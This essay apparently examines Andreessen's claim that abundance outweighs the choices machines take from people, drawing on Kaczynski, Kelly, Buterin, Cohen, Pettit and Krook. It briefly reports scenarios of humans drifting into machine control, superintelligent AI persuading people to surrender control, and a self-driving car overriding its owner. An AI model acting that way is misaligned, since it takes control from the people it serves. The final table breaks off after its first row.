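# Marc Andreessen's claim that abundance outweighs the choices machines take from us

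## What did Andreessen write, and what does he concede?

Marc Andreessen is an American software developer who became an investor. In 1993 he helped create Mosaic, one of the first web browsers. He later co-founded Netscape, and in 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). On 16 October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on his Substack newsletter and on the firm's website, as Fortune (2023) reported that day. It is an essay of about 5,200 words in defence of technology, markets and economic growth, and the words "We believe" occur in it more than a hundred times.

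In two sentences near the end, Andreessen concedes that machines take choices away from people but argues that the wealth machines produce gives people more freedom than they lose. His argument is part of an old dispute about whether people who leave decisions to machines end up more or less free.

### The two sentences and their neighbours

The two sentences (from here on, "the passage") appear in "The Meaning of Life", the twelfth of the fifteen parts of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Andreessen begins that part by calling techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", open to people of the left and the right. He writes that its followers concentrate on material things "to open the aperture on how we may choose to live".

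Andreessen begins the passage with "a common critique of technology", that it "removes choice from our lives as machines make decisions for us". He calls this "undoubtedly true" but "more than offset by the freedom to create our lives", which "flows from the material abundance created by our use of machines". Just after the passage, he writes that abundance makes room for religion, politics and "choices of how to live, socially and individually", and he calls technology "liberatory". The copy at a16z has the same wording.

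The neighbouring sentences are both about choosing how to live, so Andreessen is comparing freedom gained with freedom lost. He claims that people end up with more freedom overall, which is bolder than claiming that a warm house and a full refrigerator are worth some loss of freedom.

When Andreessen writes about machines making decisions, he is summarizing what other people say. Quoting him from "removes choice from our lives" onward, without the words "common critique", makes the complaint look like his own observation. This is only slightly misleading, since he endorses the complaint immediately afterward. Silicon Florist's *a16z releases “Techno-Optimist Manifesto”* (2023), a blog post published two days after the essay, kept the attribution to critics when it presented the passage as a short summary of the whole essay. That overstates the importance of the passage, which is only 46 words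 long.

As a concession it is unusually complete. Andreessen could have replied that people hand over only trivial decisions, or that they do so willingly and can take the decisions back. He uses none of these defences. He accepts both the loss and its cause, and rests everything on the size of the gain. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Machines make decisions that people would otherwise have made, and people lose those choices.
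2. The use of machines creates material abundance.
3. Material abundance gives people freedom to create their own lives.
4. The freedom gained in this way is greater than the freedom lost.

He defends the second step at length elsewhere in the manifesto, but he asserts the third without argument. He offers only the phrase "more than offset" for the fourth, on which the conclusion depends.

Andreessen writes "machines", a word that covers traffic lights and thermostats as well as software that screens job applicants, and he never mentions AI in the passage. He names no kind of decision, so a reader cannot tell whether he means choosing a route to work or deciding a court case. He gives no unit for comparing lost choices with gained freedoms, and no evidence that anyone has compared them. The essay has no notes. "In lieu of detailed endnotes and citations", he recommends the work of 56 "patron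 saints", including Adam Smith and the fictional character John Galt.

In the manifesto's section on AI, headed "Intelligence", Andreessen describes AI as "a universal problem solver". He expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes, among other causes. A car that avoids crashes by driving itself would be a plain case of delegation, which means letting a machine make a decision that a person could have made. But he doesn't mention lost choices in that section.

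He soon had a chance to expand on the passage. Within a week of the manifesto's publication, the firm released a podcast about it, *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). On 1 January 2026 it reissued an October 2023 conversation on the same subject as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). The firm's descriptions mention listeners' questions, the quality of life, marginalized communities and the long-term future, but neither mentions decisions made by machines, so they give no sign that he developed the point.

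### What abundance means, and what it is for

Andreessen is more exact about abundance than about freedom. He writes, "We believe the measure of abundance is falling prices". When the price of a good drops, everyone who buys it can buy more with the same money, which he treats as a raise in income. If a household spends a fifth of its income on a good and the price halves, the household can buy the same amount and have an extra tenth of its income to spend on other things. If many prices fall together, the result is what Andreessen calls "an upward explosion of buying power, real income, and quality of life".

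He proposes a feedback loop between intelligence and energy, in which each makes the other cheaper and more plentiful. If both become "too cheap to meter", he expects all physical goods to become "as cheap as pencils". He chose the pencil because it is complicated to manufacture, yet nobody minds much when a borrower doesn't return one. He wants to bring as many prices as possible close to zero, until almost everyone can have the goods. He cites Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as everyone else, and extends it to the browser, the smartphone and the chatbot.

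Falling prices measure purchasing power, which is at most one ingredient of the "freedom to create our lives". Andreessen therefore measures this freedom only indirectly, and he doesn't measure the choices people lose to machines at all. He also gives abundance different purposes in different places. In the section "Abundance", the "ultimate payoff" can be more people, perhaps 50 billion or more, and through them more ideas and technology. Only the section "The Meaning of Life" presents abundance as room for each person to decide how to live. The two purposes are compatible, but the passage depends on the second, which he discusses much less.

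### Masters of technology who lose choices to it

Several other lines in the manifesto are, at first sight, hard to reconcile with the concession. Andreessen writes that we are and will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". He writes that the techno-capital machine, his name for markets and innovation together, "works for us", and then adds, "All the machines work for us." He also says he believes in "local knowledge, the people with actual information making decisions", and in "liberating people to make their own choices".

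On one reading, these lines contradict the passage. If it is "undoubtedly true" that machines make decisions for us and so remove choice, then we are not the masters in those matters, and "always" is false. The line about local knowledge adds to the contradiction. Andreessen takes the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that a central planner cannot run an economy because the relevant information is scattered among the people on the spot. A single program that decides for millions of users, on one company's terms, looks more like the planner than like those people.

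The other reading separates control over technology as a whole from particular choices within a life. People design and buy the machines and can replace or abandon them. In that sense they remain masters, even when a machine makes a particular decision without their input. A passenger on an airliner has no say in what the autopilot does but has chosen to fly. Hayek's point also holds on this reading, because it is an argument against central planning of an economy, and a navigation program with live traffic data may have better local information than the driver.

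The second reading is fairer because it fits the wording: the passage refers to decisions in "our lives", while the line about mastery is about technology in general. But on this reading, the "we" who remain masters are humanity, or perhaps the owners and buyers of machines, while the "us" who lose choices are individuals, and often different people. When an employer buys software to set shifts, for example, the employer has chosen the machine and the staff live with its decisions. The reading also depends on an unstated assumption that many small losses of choice do not add up to an overall loss of control. The best-known version of the critique Andreessen is answering is an attack on that assumption.

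### Where the critique comes from

Andreessen calls the critique common but does not say whose it is. It dates back to at least 1976, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published a version of it. According to Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, which people can eventually program a machine to do. Choosing comes from judgment, which involves emotions and other things that can't be reduced to calculation. Weizenbaum concluded that people should never leave important decisions to computers, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom.

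The distinction matters for Andreessen's first sentence, which uses "choice" and "decisions" side by side as if the machine simply took over what the person used to do. If Weizenbaum is right, the machine calculates an answer without judgment and nothing takes over the choosing, so the loss is more than a change in who decides.

Later technologists argued about the version by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. In a few paragraphs near the end of his manifesto, which The Washington Post published in 1995, he supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people, and he considers two cases.

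In the first, the machines make their own decisions without human oversight. Kaczynski expects this to happen gradually, without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. At each step, people have good reason to let machines make more of the decisions, because the results are better. Meanwhile, society grows more complex, until no human being can make the necessary decisions intelligently. By then people have "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions", since switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

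In the second case, control stays with "a tiny elite". In one outcome Kaczynski imagines, which seems benign, the elite makes sure that everyone has their physical needs met and a wholesome hobby. He writes that such people might be happy but "most certainly will not be free", and he compares them to domestic animals. (Andreessen uses a similar image, "zoo animals", for people who live on a universal basic income.) Kaczynski grants the abundance here but denies that freedom comes with it, which directly contradicts the third step of Andreessen's argument. He asserts this as flatly as Andreessen asserts the opposite, though he does give something of a reason, that the elite would hold all the power over the large systems on which everyone else depends.

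Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and then its chief scientist, came across these paragraphs in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy (2000) quoted them at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the magazine Wired, and noted that Kurzweil's readers learn that Kaczynski wrote them only after turning the page. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", and one of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of his, but he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". His article then moved to a different danger, technologies that can copy themselves. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that such developments are inevitable and call for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The exchange was not mainly about dependence on machine decisions.

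Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, addresses the point directly in *The Unabomber Was Right*, a 2009 essay on his blog, The Technium. He quotes the paragraph about drift and admits that he finds it "hard to argue against". He observes that autopilots already fly complicated aircraft and algorithms run the electrical grid, and that for such services "turning off the switch is not an option". He also accepts that technologies which begin as optional can become close to compulsory, as cars have.

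Kelly rejects the premise that technology robs people of freedom overall. Adopting a technology closes some options and opens many others, so that "the net gain is a plus of freedom, choices, and possibilities". His main evidence is that people all over the world leave mountain huts much like Kaczynski's cabin for cities, knowing what they give up. Kelly thinks Kaczynski wrongly preferred great latitude among a few choices to modest latitude among a growing number. Kaczynski could hoe his potatoes at any hour, but he could do little else. The evidence is real but weak, because people who move to a city may want income more than freedom, and their choice to move tells us little about machines that will make decisions for them later.

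Kelly's reply has circulated widely. He discussed Kaczynski again in his book *What Technology Wants*. Overcoming Bias' *What Tech Wants* quotes the book on his reasons for citing Kaczynski at length, and the blog The Roots of Progress endorses the net-gain argument in Kelly's own words.

Like Kelly's reply, Andreessen's passage makes a concession and then claims a net gain, and both Kelly and Kurzweil are on his list of patron saints. That is not enough to show borrowing. He cites Kurzweil in the text only for the idea that technological progress speeds itself up, and he doesn't mention Kelly outside the list. Kelly weighs options lost against options gained and points to what people do when they can move, while Andreessen weighs lost choices against a freedom that comes from cheap goods and cites no evidence. Kelly is also more guarded. He writes of "a cost we are only beginning to reckon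 with" and says that the gains outweigh it "so far", while Andreessen's "more than offset" has no time limit.

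## How have critics and sympathisers read it?

Early readers argued mostly about the manifesto's tone and politics. The news site VentureBeat put Andreessen's list of enemies in its headline. The list includes "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management", though Andreessen adds that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people.

Andreessen also writes that it is "a form of murder" when slowing AI down leads to deaths that AI would have prevented. David Meyer (2023), in his Fortune column *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. Yuval Levin (2024), in *For Whom Shall We Build?*, admired much of the manifesto but saw "embarrassing moral imbecility" in the line about murder.

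Readers also noticed that Andreessen paraphrases the Futurist manifesto of 1909, which he calls only "a manifesto of a different time and place". Its author, the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, helped write the manifesto of Italian Fascism ten years later. Marinetti wanted poetry to be a violent assault on unknown forces, and Andreessen substitutes technology for poetry. Andreessen also includes Marinetti in his list of patron saints.

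Several critics treated the essay as a statement of faith. Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) called it a "religious catechism". In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell called it an "apostolic credo" and compared it to the creed of the Saint-Simonians, French followers of Henri de Saint-Simon who wanted engineers to remake society. Hayek, one of Andreessen's patron saints, had attacked that creed.

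Andreessen could answer the charge of faith by saying that he believes in "testing ideas empirically" and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman against "answers that can't be questioned". The passage gives him some support, since it doesn't begin with "We believe" and it grants a critic's point outright. But the charge is fair when applied to his claim that the gain exceeds the loss, because he only asserts it.

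Defenders replied on economic grounds. *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, a post on the newsletter Faster, Please!, accused the reviewers of misunderstanding why everyone used to be poor and why that has changed. This defends the second step of Andreessen's argument, that machines create abundance, but his critics did not always deny that step. OnlySky's *The blind, dangerous enthusiasm of a ‘Techno-Optimist’* even accepted part of the third step, agreeing that more people can do research, make art and enjoy leisure because a few people's labour can now support everyone.

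Very few readers have commented directly on the passage. Silicon Florist quoted it as a summary of the essay and did not argue with it. The artist Ben Grosser published a redacted copy of the manifesto that keeps little besides the words about growth and conquest, and from this passage he kept only the word "more". That is a joke about appetite, but the argument does depend on that word. Other readers discussed the same subject without quoting the passage, so their arguments apply to it only indirectly.

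### Whose choices increase?

The economics writer Noah Smith (2023), in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, endorsed the manifesto and then restated techno-optimism in his own terms. He argues that technology expands the set of things a society can consume, and so expands "our collective set of choices", but does not always expand individual choice. His example is going off the grid, which has become much harder with the internet and the mobile phone. Humanity as a whole could still decide to return to a world where it is easy, but people in 1960 could not choose between the two worlds because the connected one did not exist.

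In this example, a person who would like to live without a phone loses that option because everyone else bought one and banks and employers came to expect it, not because anyone handed a decision to a machine. Andreessen's concession is too narrow because technology also takes choices away through other people's use of it. The example also complicates his comparison of gains and losses, since the person who wanted to stay off the grid has lost something, while humanity has gained an option that no one can take up alone.

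Smith connects the two kinds of choice with a belief that societies, on average and over the long run, will choose in ways that widen individual choice. He admits that this "often doesn't pan out", as when the Soviet Union invented important technologies but impoverished its people. Americans use networked cameras to watch their pet rabbits, but the Chinese state also uses them to watch its citizens, which he calls a stern challenge to his optimism. He remains conditionally optimistic. Factory work became tolerable because societies passed labour laws, and he expects new technologies to need similar effort.

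Andreessen answers that markets are "an inherently individualistic way to achieve superior collective outcomes". Every sale needs a willing buyer, so no committee chooses on anyone's behalf. That works for people who bought phones, but not for someone who wanted to do without one and took no part in the sales. His reply on surveillance is better. He writes that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace" and that weak ones lose to autocratic rivals. But this makes freedom depend on who has the technology and how they are governed. That is close to Smith's condition, which is missing from the passage.

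### Abundance without agency

Six weeks after the manifesto appeared, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied with *My techno-optimism* (2023). He shares the hope of a "vastly brighter" future but thinks that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit will not find the right direction automatically. He points to the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and to solar panels, which became cheap after worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them for decades. He credits deliberate, coordinated action for both, not Andreessen's "techno-capital machine".

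Buterin's argument about AI addresses the passage more directly. For *My techno-optimism* he asked people to name a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. The most common answer by far was the Culture, the interstellar civilization in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its citizens are comfortable and healthy, can live for centuries and never run out of entertainment. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run everything, and when people do something important they are usually carrying out a Mind's plan. Buterin concludes that in a world dominated by superintelligent AI, even if the AI is friendly, it is very hard for humans to be "anything other than pets".

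The Culture is a useful test of Andreessen's argument because its conditions are so favourable to it. Machines make the decisions, but abundance is complete and people have enormous freedom to arrange their own lives. If abundance more than offsets lost choices anywhere, it should do so there. Buterin still doesn't want that future. He wants people to "retain meaningful agency over the world", and he treats this as a requirement, so more comfort cannot make up for its loss.

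Farrell discusses the same novels and calls the Culture, including its AI overseers, "a very attractive future". He and Buterin agree about what life there is like but disagree about whether it is good. More evidence about abundance would not settle their disagreement, because they value different things. Buterin cares about steering the world, while Andreessen writes of the "freedom to create our lives", which citizens of the Culture have in plenty. The example is an objection to the passage only for readers who think that being free includes having a share in running the world.

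Buterin also doubts that people could keep control while leaving the thinking to machines. He argues that where there is competition, civilizations that let machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human control. The machines might also persuade people to give up control. He asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and guesses that most adults could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. His remedy is to build AI that extends human thinking, beginning with tools that let a person and a program revise a picture together and ending with brain-computer interfaces and perhaps uploaded minds. He acknowledges the worries that such steps are irreversible and could favour the powerful. His willingness to take such drastic steps to keep human agency shows that he is far from thinking abundance makes up for losing it.

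Andreessen's text contains a good deal that he could use in reply. He believes in "Augmented Intelligence just as much as" in artificial intelligence, and expects intelligent machines to expand what intelligent humans can do. He doesn't want people to be pets either, and rejects a universal basic income because "man was meant to be useful, to be productive, to be proud". But this reply weakens the passage, because people on a generous basic income have goods and free time, and Andreessen thinks they still lack something essential. By his own account, then, people need to be useful as well as to have abundance. He avoids the difficulty by predicting that "job growth can continue forever", so the passage depends on a forecast about work that he doesn't mention there.

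Andreessen seems to have liked Buterin's essay. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin in 2024 for the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, thought the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a prominent account warning of AI catastrophe had ever shared approvingly. We can't tell from a repost which parts Andreessen agreed with, and Buterin spends much of the essay praising technology.

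In May 2026 Andreessen's own firm released an interview, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*. According to the firm's description, they discussed the risks of relying too much on automated systems and why thinking for oneself may matter more as AI improves. This shifts the concern from galactic civilizations to daily habits, which are closer to what Andreessen concedes when he writes that machines "make decisions for us".

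The larger worry is no longer confined to fiction. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory, who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently and thought this much better than extinction. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regard such a handover as one of the better outcomes. The evidence is anecdotal and was gathered in three weeks, but these people accept a loss of choice on a scale that Andreessen never considers, mainly because they fear something worse.

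### Who owns the machines that decide?

Meyer addresses the part of the text closest to the passage, the claim opening the same part of the manifesto that techno-optimism is not a political philosophy. He finds this implausible because the course of a society's progress is "inherently political". He says he craves the abundance Andreessen describes, but objects to Andreessen treating risk management, sustainability and ethics as enemies. Meyer sees them as ways for a society to choose its path to abundance according to its own needs and desires.

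Andreessen would reply that abundance makes room for politics, so people produce the wealth first and then argue about how to live. He also sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system, because markets pay for it. This is reasonable for decisions about how to spend wealth, but it fails for decisions made by machines, because someone has to settle what a machine may decide, and by what rules, before it produces anything. If people leave the politics until abundance has arrived, the builders will already have settled those questions.

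Hallam Stevens focuses on the people who build technology in a 2023 article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. He calls the manifesto "a vision of dominance", in which people like Andreessen develop and profit from inventions without interference, including inventions that taxpayers funded. He compares this outlook to colonialism, quoting Andreessen's lines about mapping uncharted territory and bringing home the spoils. The comparison is strained, because the territory is technological and the same sentence mentions "conquering dragons". Stevens makes a stronger point when he lists companies that Andreessen's firm has invested in, including Facebook and Lyft. Facebook's software selects what its users see, and Lyft's sets fares and offers rides to drivers. These machines that "make decisions for us" belong to companies in which Andreessen has had a financial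 interest.

Against the charge of dominance, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus and writes that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value, while the other 98% flows to society. He also names monopolies and cartels among his enemies and expects markets to prevent them. But the 2% measures only the creators' share of the money. A company could pass on nearly all the value of its software to users through low prices and still make every decision about how the software treats them. The passage deals only with abundance, which can spread widely while a few keep the power to decide.

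Farrell doubts that even the abundance spreads by itself. He draws on *Power and Progress*, a 2023 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that the gains from new technology reach most people only when workers and others organise enough "countervailing power" to claim them. Early factory owners treated workers as cogs and used machines and surveillance to get more out of them, and employers now use AI to replace or watch workers. Andreessen answers with the standard economic argument that technology raises productivity and wages follow, which he says "300 years of history" prove. Wages did rise enormously over those three centuries, but Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers had to fight for their share, and a long-run average does little for someone whose working life falls in a bad period.

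Buterin ran nine small polls on three social platforms, asking whether respondents would rather see a single group (a company, a government or an international body, depending on the poll) monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or see AI delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay each time. His followers are not a representative sample of the public, but many are technology enthusiasts, and most respondents were willing to put off ten years of abundance to keep one owner from controlling it. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports that he was still making the case in December 2026, arguing that safety should not depend on one laboratory having a decisive lead.

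### What is the freedom for?

Levin, a conservative political analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, praises Andreessen for rejecting despair and passivity. But he thinks the manifesto needs "a fuller anthropology", an account of what a person is and what it means to flourish. In his view, people most need to build families and communities, and commitment to the next generation sometimes requires slowing technology down. Levin also thinks Andreessen has the order backward in expecting abundance to lead to more people, because people build for the future only once they care about those who will live in it.

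Levin doesn't discuss machines that decide for us, but his criticism applies to the "freedom to create our lives". Andreessen doesn't explain in the passage what a well-made life would be, so a reader can't tell which lost choices matter. Letting a program choose a spouse or a child's school might be a serious loss if making such decisions is part of what Levin means by flourishing.

Andreessen partly explains elsewhere in the manifesto what he thinks a good life is. He believes in "flourishing through excellence", an idea he takes from the Greeks, and ranks the satisfaction of building something above wealth and fame. He ends his list of enemies with Nietzsche's Last Man, who is comfortable and wants nothing more. He could also say that he deliberately leaves each person to decide what a good life is. Both positions are respectable, but they require different tests of his claim. If each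 person decides, whether abundance offsets the loss will vary from person to person, and Andreessen cannot announce the result for everyone. If excellence is the measure, he has to show that people can still achieve it after machines take over decisions that used to give them practice.

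## Can freedom gained through abundance make up for choices lost?

Whether a gain in freedom can offset a loss depends on what freedom is, and Andreessen never defines it. His argument can be stated as four premises: (1) machines that decide for us remove choices, (2) using machines creates abundance, (3) abundance gives us freedom to shape our lives, and (4) we gain more freedom than we lose. Premise 2, which also requires the abundance to reach us, is mostly a question of economic fact. The other three depend on what counts as a choice and as freedom, and philosophers have long disagreed about both.

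### Does delegation remove choices?

Andreessen calls premise 1 "undoubtedly true", but it is false of much everyday delegation. A driver who asks a navigation program for a route can ignore it at the next junction. She makes fewer decisions, but she can still choose any route she could before, and she has the new option of letting the program choose.

The premise is true when someone who has delegated a decision can't take it back, either because the machine doesn't allow it or because she has forgotten how to do the job herself. The loss is different when somebody else does the delegating. If a bank lets software decide loan applications, the applicant doesn't lose a decision, since it was never hers, but she does lose the chance to argue with a loan officer. Andreessen's phrase "make decisions for us" covers both decisions we used to make and decisions about us.

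Some philosophers would say that the driver has lost something even though she can overrule the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes Charles Taylor's distinction between freedom as an opportunity, meaning how many options a person has, and freedom as an exercise, meaning actually directing one's own life. On the exercise view, someone who lets programs decide nearly everything is less free, even if she could stop tomorrow.

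The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin asked whether losing a choice is always a loss. He thinks an extra option can hurt people even when they are free to ignore it, according to Pomona College's course notes on his article "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" In an old illustration that isn't Dworkin's, a night clerk who can open the safe is in more danger from robbers than one who can't. Dworkin also observed that most people don't want the most extensive liberty possible, because they want limits on things such as drug use and pollution, as Pomona College's *Dworkin on choice* explains.

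If Dworkin is right, some of the choices that machines remove were not worth having. This supports Andreessen's claim less than it seems to, because the options that abundance adds may not be worth having either.

Dworkin's account of autonomy helps Andreessen more. *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) treats autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of one's deeper values. Someone who wants to live under the discipline of a monastery is not less autonomous for that reason alone. By the same reasoning, people can exercise autonomy in choosing what to delegate. A doctor who lets a program order her groceries so that she has more time for her patients is directing her life by her own values. But the account requires some reflection, so someone who delegates only because the software came with the feature switched on has not exercised autonomy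 in this sense.

### Does abundance make people freer?

The best argument for premise 3 comes from a socialist, the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Jacobin's *A Lack of Money Means a Lack of Freedom* (2023) introduces as a Marxist. In his 2001 essay *Freedom and Money*, Cohen set out to refute a standard argument from the political right, which defines freedom as the absence of interference by other people. According to that argument, poor people lack means, but nobody is interfering with them, so they are as free as the rich and merely less able to use their freedom. Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls accepted this reasoning, though both wanted governments to relieve poverty.

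Cohen accepts the definition but denies that poor people are free from interference. He imagines a healthy woman who can't afford to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is able to board the train, but the conductor will put her off if she has no ticket. If she tries to take a sweater home from Selfridges without paying, someone will stop her at the door. Money removes this interference, which Cohen thinks is its whole point.

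Cohen illustrates this with an imagined society without money, in which the state gives each person tickets listing what they may do, and armed force stops anyone who tries something else. The tickets plainly set out people's freedoms. Cohen argues that money is nearly the same, because a sum of money is a licence to perform any one of a huge number of combinations of actions. The match isn't perfect, since an owner may refuse to sell something or may give it away, but he considers the difference small.

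This gives Andreessen a reason to count cheap goods as freedom, which the passage lacks. When prices fall, the same banknote lets its holder do more. When a price falls to almost nothing, as with his pencils, there is hardly any interference left for money to remove.

But if he accepts the argument, he also has to accept that poverty makes people in market societies less free. Cohen concludes that the left's protest against poverty is a plea for freedom to be distributed much more equally. The argument also conflicts with Hayek, who counted only deliberate coercion as a loss of freedom, so a recession can shrink people's options without making them less free. By the same logic, falling prices can widen their options without making them freer. Andreessen has to give up either Hayek's definition or premise 3.

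The argument covers only part of the "freedom to create our lives". Money lets people get things that are for sale without the owners stopping them. Cohen distinguishes this "money freedom" from political freedoms such as speech and assembly, and he doesn't suggest that more of one makes up for less of the other.

### Counting what is lost and gained

Premise 4 needs a common scale for comparing lost choices with the freedom gained through abundance. One is supplied by the view of freedom as options, on which a person is freer the more things they are able to do, given their money and time. On that scale, lost choices and new purchasing power both change how many things a person can do, though these options are hard to count.

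An imaginary household hands 30 decisions a week to software, covering meals, shopping, bills, routes and appointments. It gains ten hours a week and some money, though only the hours are counted here. Suppose for now that the household can't take the decisions back, that each decision offered five options, and that each free hour can go to any of 20 activities. The household has then given up 150 options (30 × 5) and gained 200 (10 × 20), so it seems to be ahead.

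Ian Carter, a philosopher who wrote a book on measuring freedom and co-wrote the Stanford entry, argues that we should count combinations of actions, because a person may be free to do each of two things but not both. Counted that way, the household gave up 5³⁰ combinations, about 9 × 10²⁰, and gained only 20¹⁰, about 10¹³, so it lost roughly 90 million times as many as it gained. But if we divide the same ten hours into 60 slots of ten minutes, which changes nothing in the household's life, the gain becomes 20⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁸, and the household is far ahead again.

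Anyone who counts options therefore needs a rule for telling them apart. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) treats two versions of an action as one option if the difference doesn't matter to the person, as with sending a newspaper a letter or an email. This rule is sensible, but it makes the count depend on the person's values. The economist Amartya Sen goes further and rejects value-neutral weighting. A choice between two careers can then outweigh a choice among 40 breakfast cereals.

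Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes three ways to compare the freedom offered by two sets of options. If we know nothing about people's preferences, we can only count the options in each set. If each person has a single fixed preference, we can compare the best option in each set, and the household loses nothing as long as the software always picks what its members would have picked. If people might come to have any of several preferences, one set offers more freedom only if its best option is at least as good as the other's whichever preference they end up with.

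The third case is the most realistic, and it often gives no way to rank the two arrangements. A member of the household who comes to love planning meals would be better off with the old decisions, while one who takes up the cello would be better off with the ten hours. Neither arrangement then offers more freedom than the other, so the question of whether the gain "more than offsets" the loss has no answer.

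Philosophers who hold what *Do We Have Too Much Choice* calls the Sufficiency View typically claim that, above a level close to what well-off people in rich countries already have, more choice improves neither wellbeing nor autonomy. The paper lists Dworkin among those who hold this view or seem to assume it. If they are right, premise 4 is most plausible for poor people, who would gain options they badly need. Well-off people would gain little, though they might also lose little by giving up a few choices. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, objects that having even an adequate range of options requires more than people usually suppose.

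### Wealth under someone else's power

Other philosophers deny that counting options measures freedom. Pettit, who has done most to develop the view of freedom as non-domination, holds that a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with their choices. His model is the Roman slave, who was unfree however much the master allowed. In his modern example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to. The worker can speak only with the employer's permission, which Pettit doesn't count as liberty.

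Abundance alone can't make up for being in someone else's power. A company that controls a person's affairs and makes them rich has given them many options, but it can still take those options away. Pettit includes the relationship between corporations and their consumers among those in which one side can dominate the other.

Wealth can still help people avoid domination. Someone with savings can leave a bad employer. Pettit supports welfare laws partly because they protect people in need from exploitative contracts that would put them under someone else's power. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs and moving house, but he doesn't demand protection against every petty power. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look others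 in the eye with no good reason to fear or defer to them.

Carter and other critics reply that unchecked power matters because it makes interference more likely. If they are right, we can count such power as a risk of losing some options, and enough wealth could outweigh that risk. Defenders of Pettit's view answer with the case of a kind husband in a society that allows husbands to control their wives. He is very unlikely to stop his wife from taking a job, but she still depends on his goodwill.

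The critics also object that some group could always band together against anyone, so on Pettit's view everybody is dominated. He replies that an existing agent who can interfere is different from the mere possibility that such an agent might arise. According to the Stanford entry, it is still unsettled whether freedom from domination is a separate kind of freedom. The objection about imaginary groups has little force when people delegate choices to software, because the company that runs the software already exists and knows what it can do.

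### The happy slave

Joshua Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, takes a harder line and argues that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. He imagines an AI far more intelligent than people that acts in their best interests. It decides what they eat, whom they date, what work they do and how they vote, and their lives go better. Krook compares these people to the "happy slave" of pro-slavery writers such as George Fitzhugh. Defenders of slavery argued that food and shelter made up for lost freedom. Krook responds by citing Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

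Krook's comparison can't show that real happiness would be too little to make up for lost freedom, because he says the slave's happiness isn't real. His argument would be stronger if he granted that the slave is content but still not free, because happiness and freedom are different. That is a good objection to anyone who counts comfort as freedom. It mostly doesn't apply to Andreessen, who claims that abundance gives people more ways to live, whereas slaves had very few.

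Delegation also differs from slavery, which is imposed, because people choose most delegation and can usually end it. Krook anticipates part of this reply, arguing that once AI decides much better than people do, people can keep their freedom only by accepting worse lives. He calls this a catch-22. But people still have a choice when one option is clearly better, just as a patient who always follows her doctor's advice is still free to refuse it.

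The reply works only while people can change their minds. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can freely sell himself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was the reason for respecting his decision. Krook describes a self-driving car, designed to prevent harm, that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night. The owner may have chosen the car, but if it has no override, the owner can't take back the decision to let it choose.

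Krook's claim that "no reward" can compensate for a loss of autonomy is too strong as a general rule. Employees follow instructions for pay, and soldiers enlist. If nothing could compensate for any loss of autonomy, all of them would be making a mistake. The claim is more plausible for someone who loses nearly all control. Krook writes of a tipping point at which our lives are no longer our own, but he doesn't say where it lies.

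*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* rejects his starting point, arguing that freedom of choice is not valuable for its own sake, though having more of it often leads to better results. If that is correct, good enough results can make up for lost choices. Andreessen would then do better to claim that machines improve our lives than that they make us freer.

### One household, three arrangements

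The theories disagree when we vary the terms on which the household hands over its 30 decisions. The household gains the same ten hours and the same money under all of them.

| Arrangement | Freedom as options | Freedom as non-domination | Human autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The household can override any decision and switch providers | Gain | Gain | Gain, if its members chose what to delegate |
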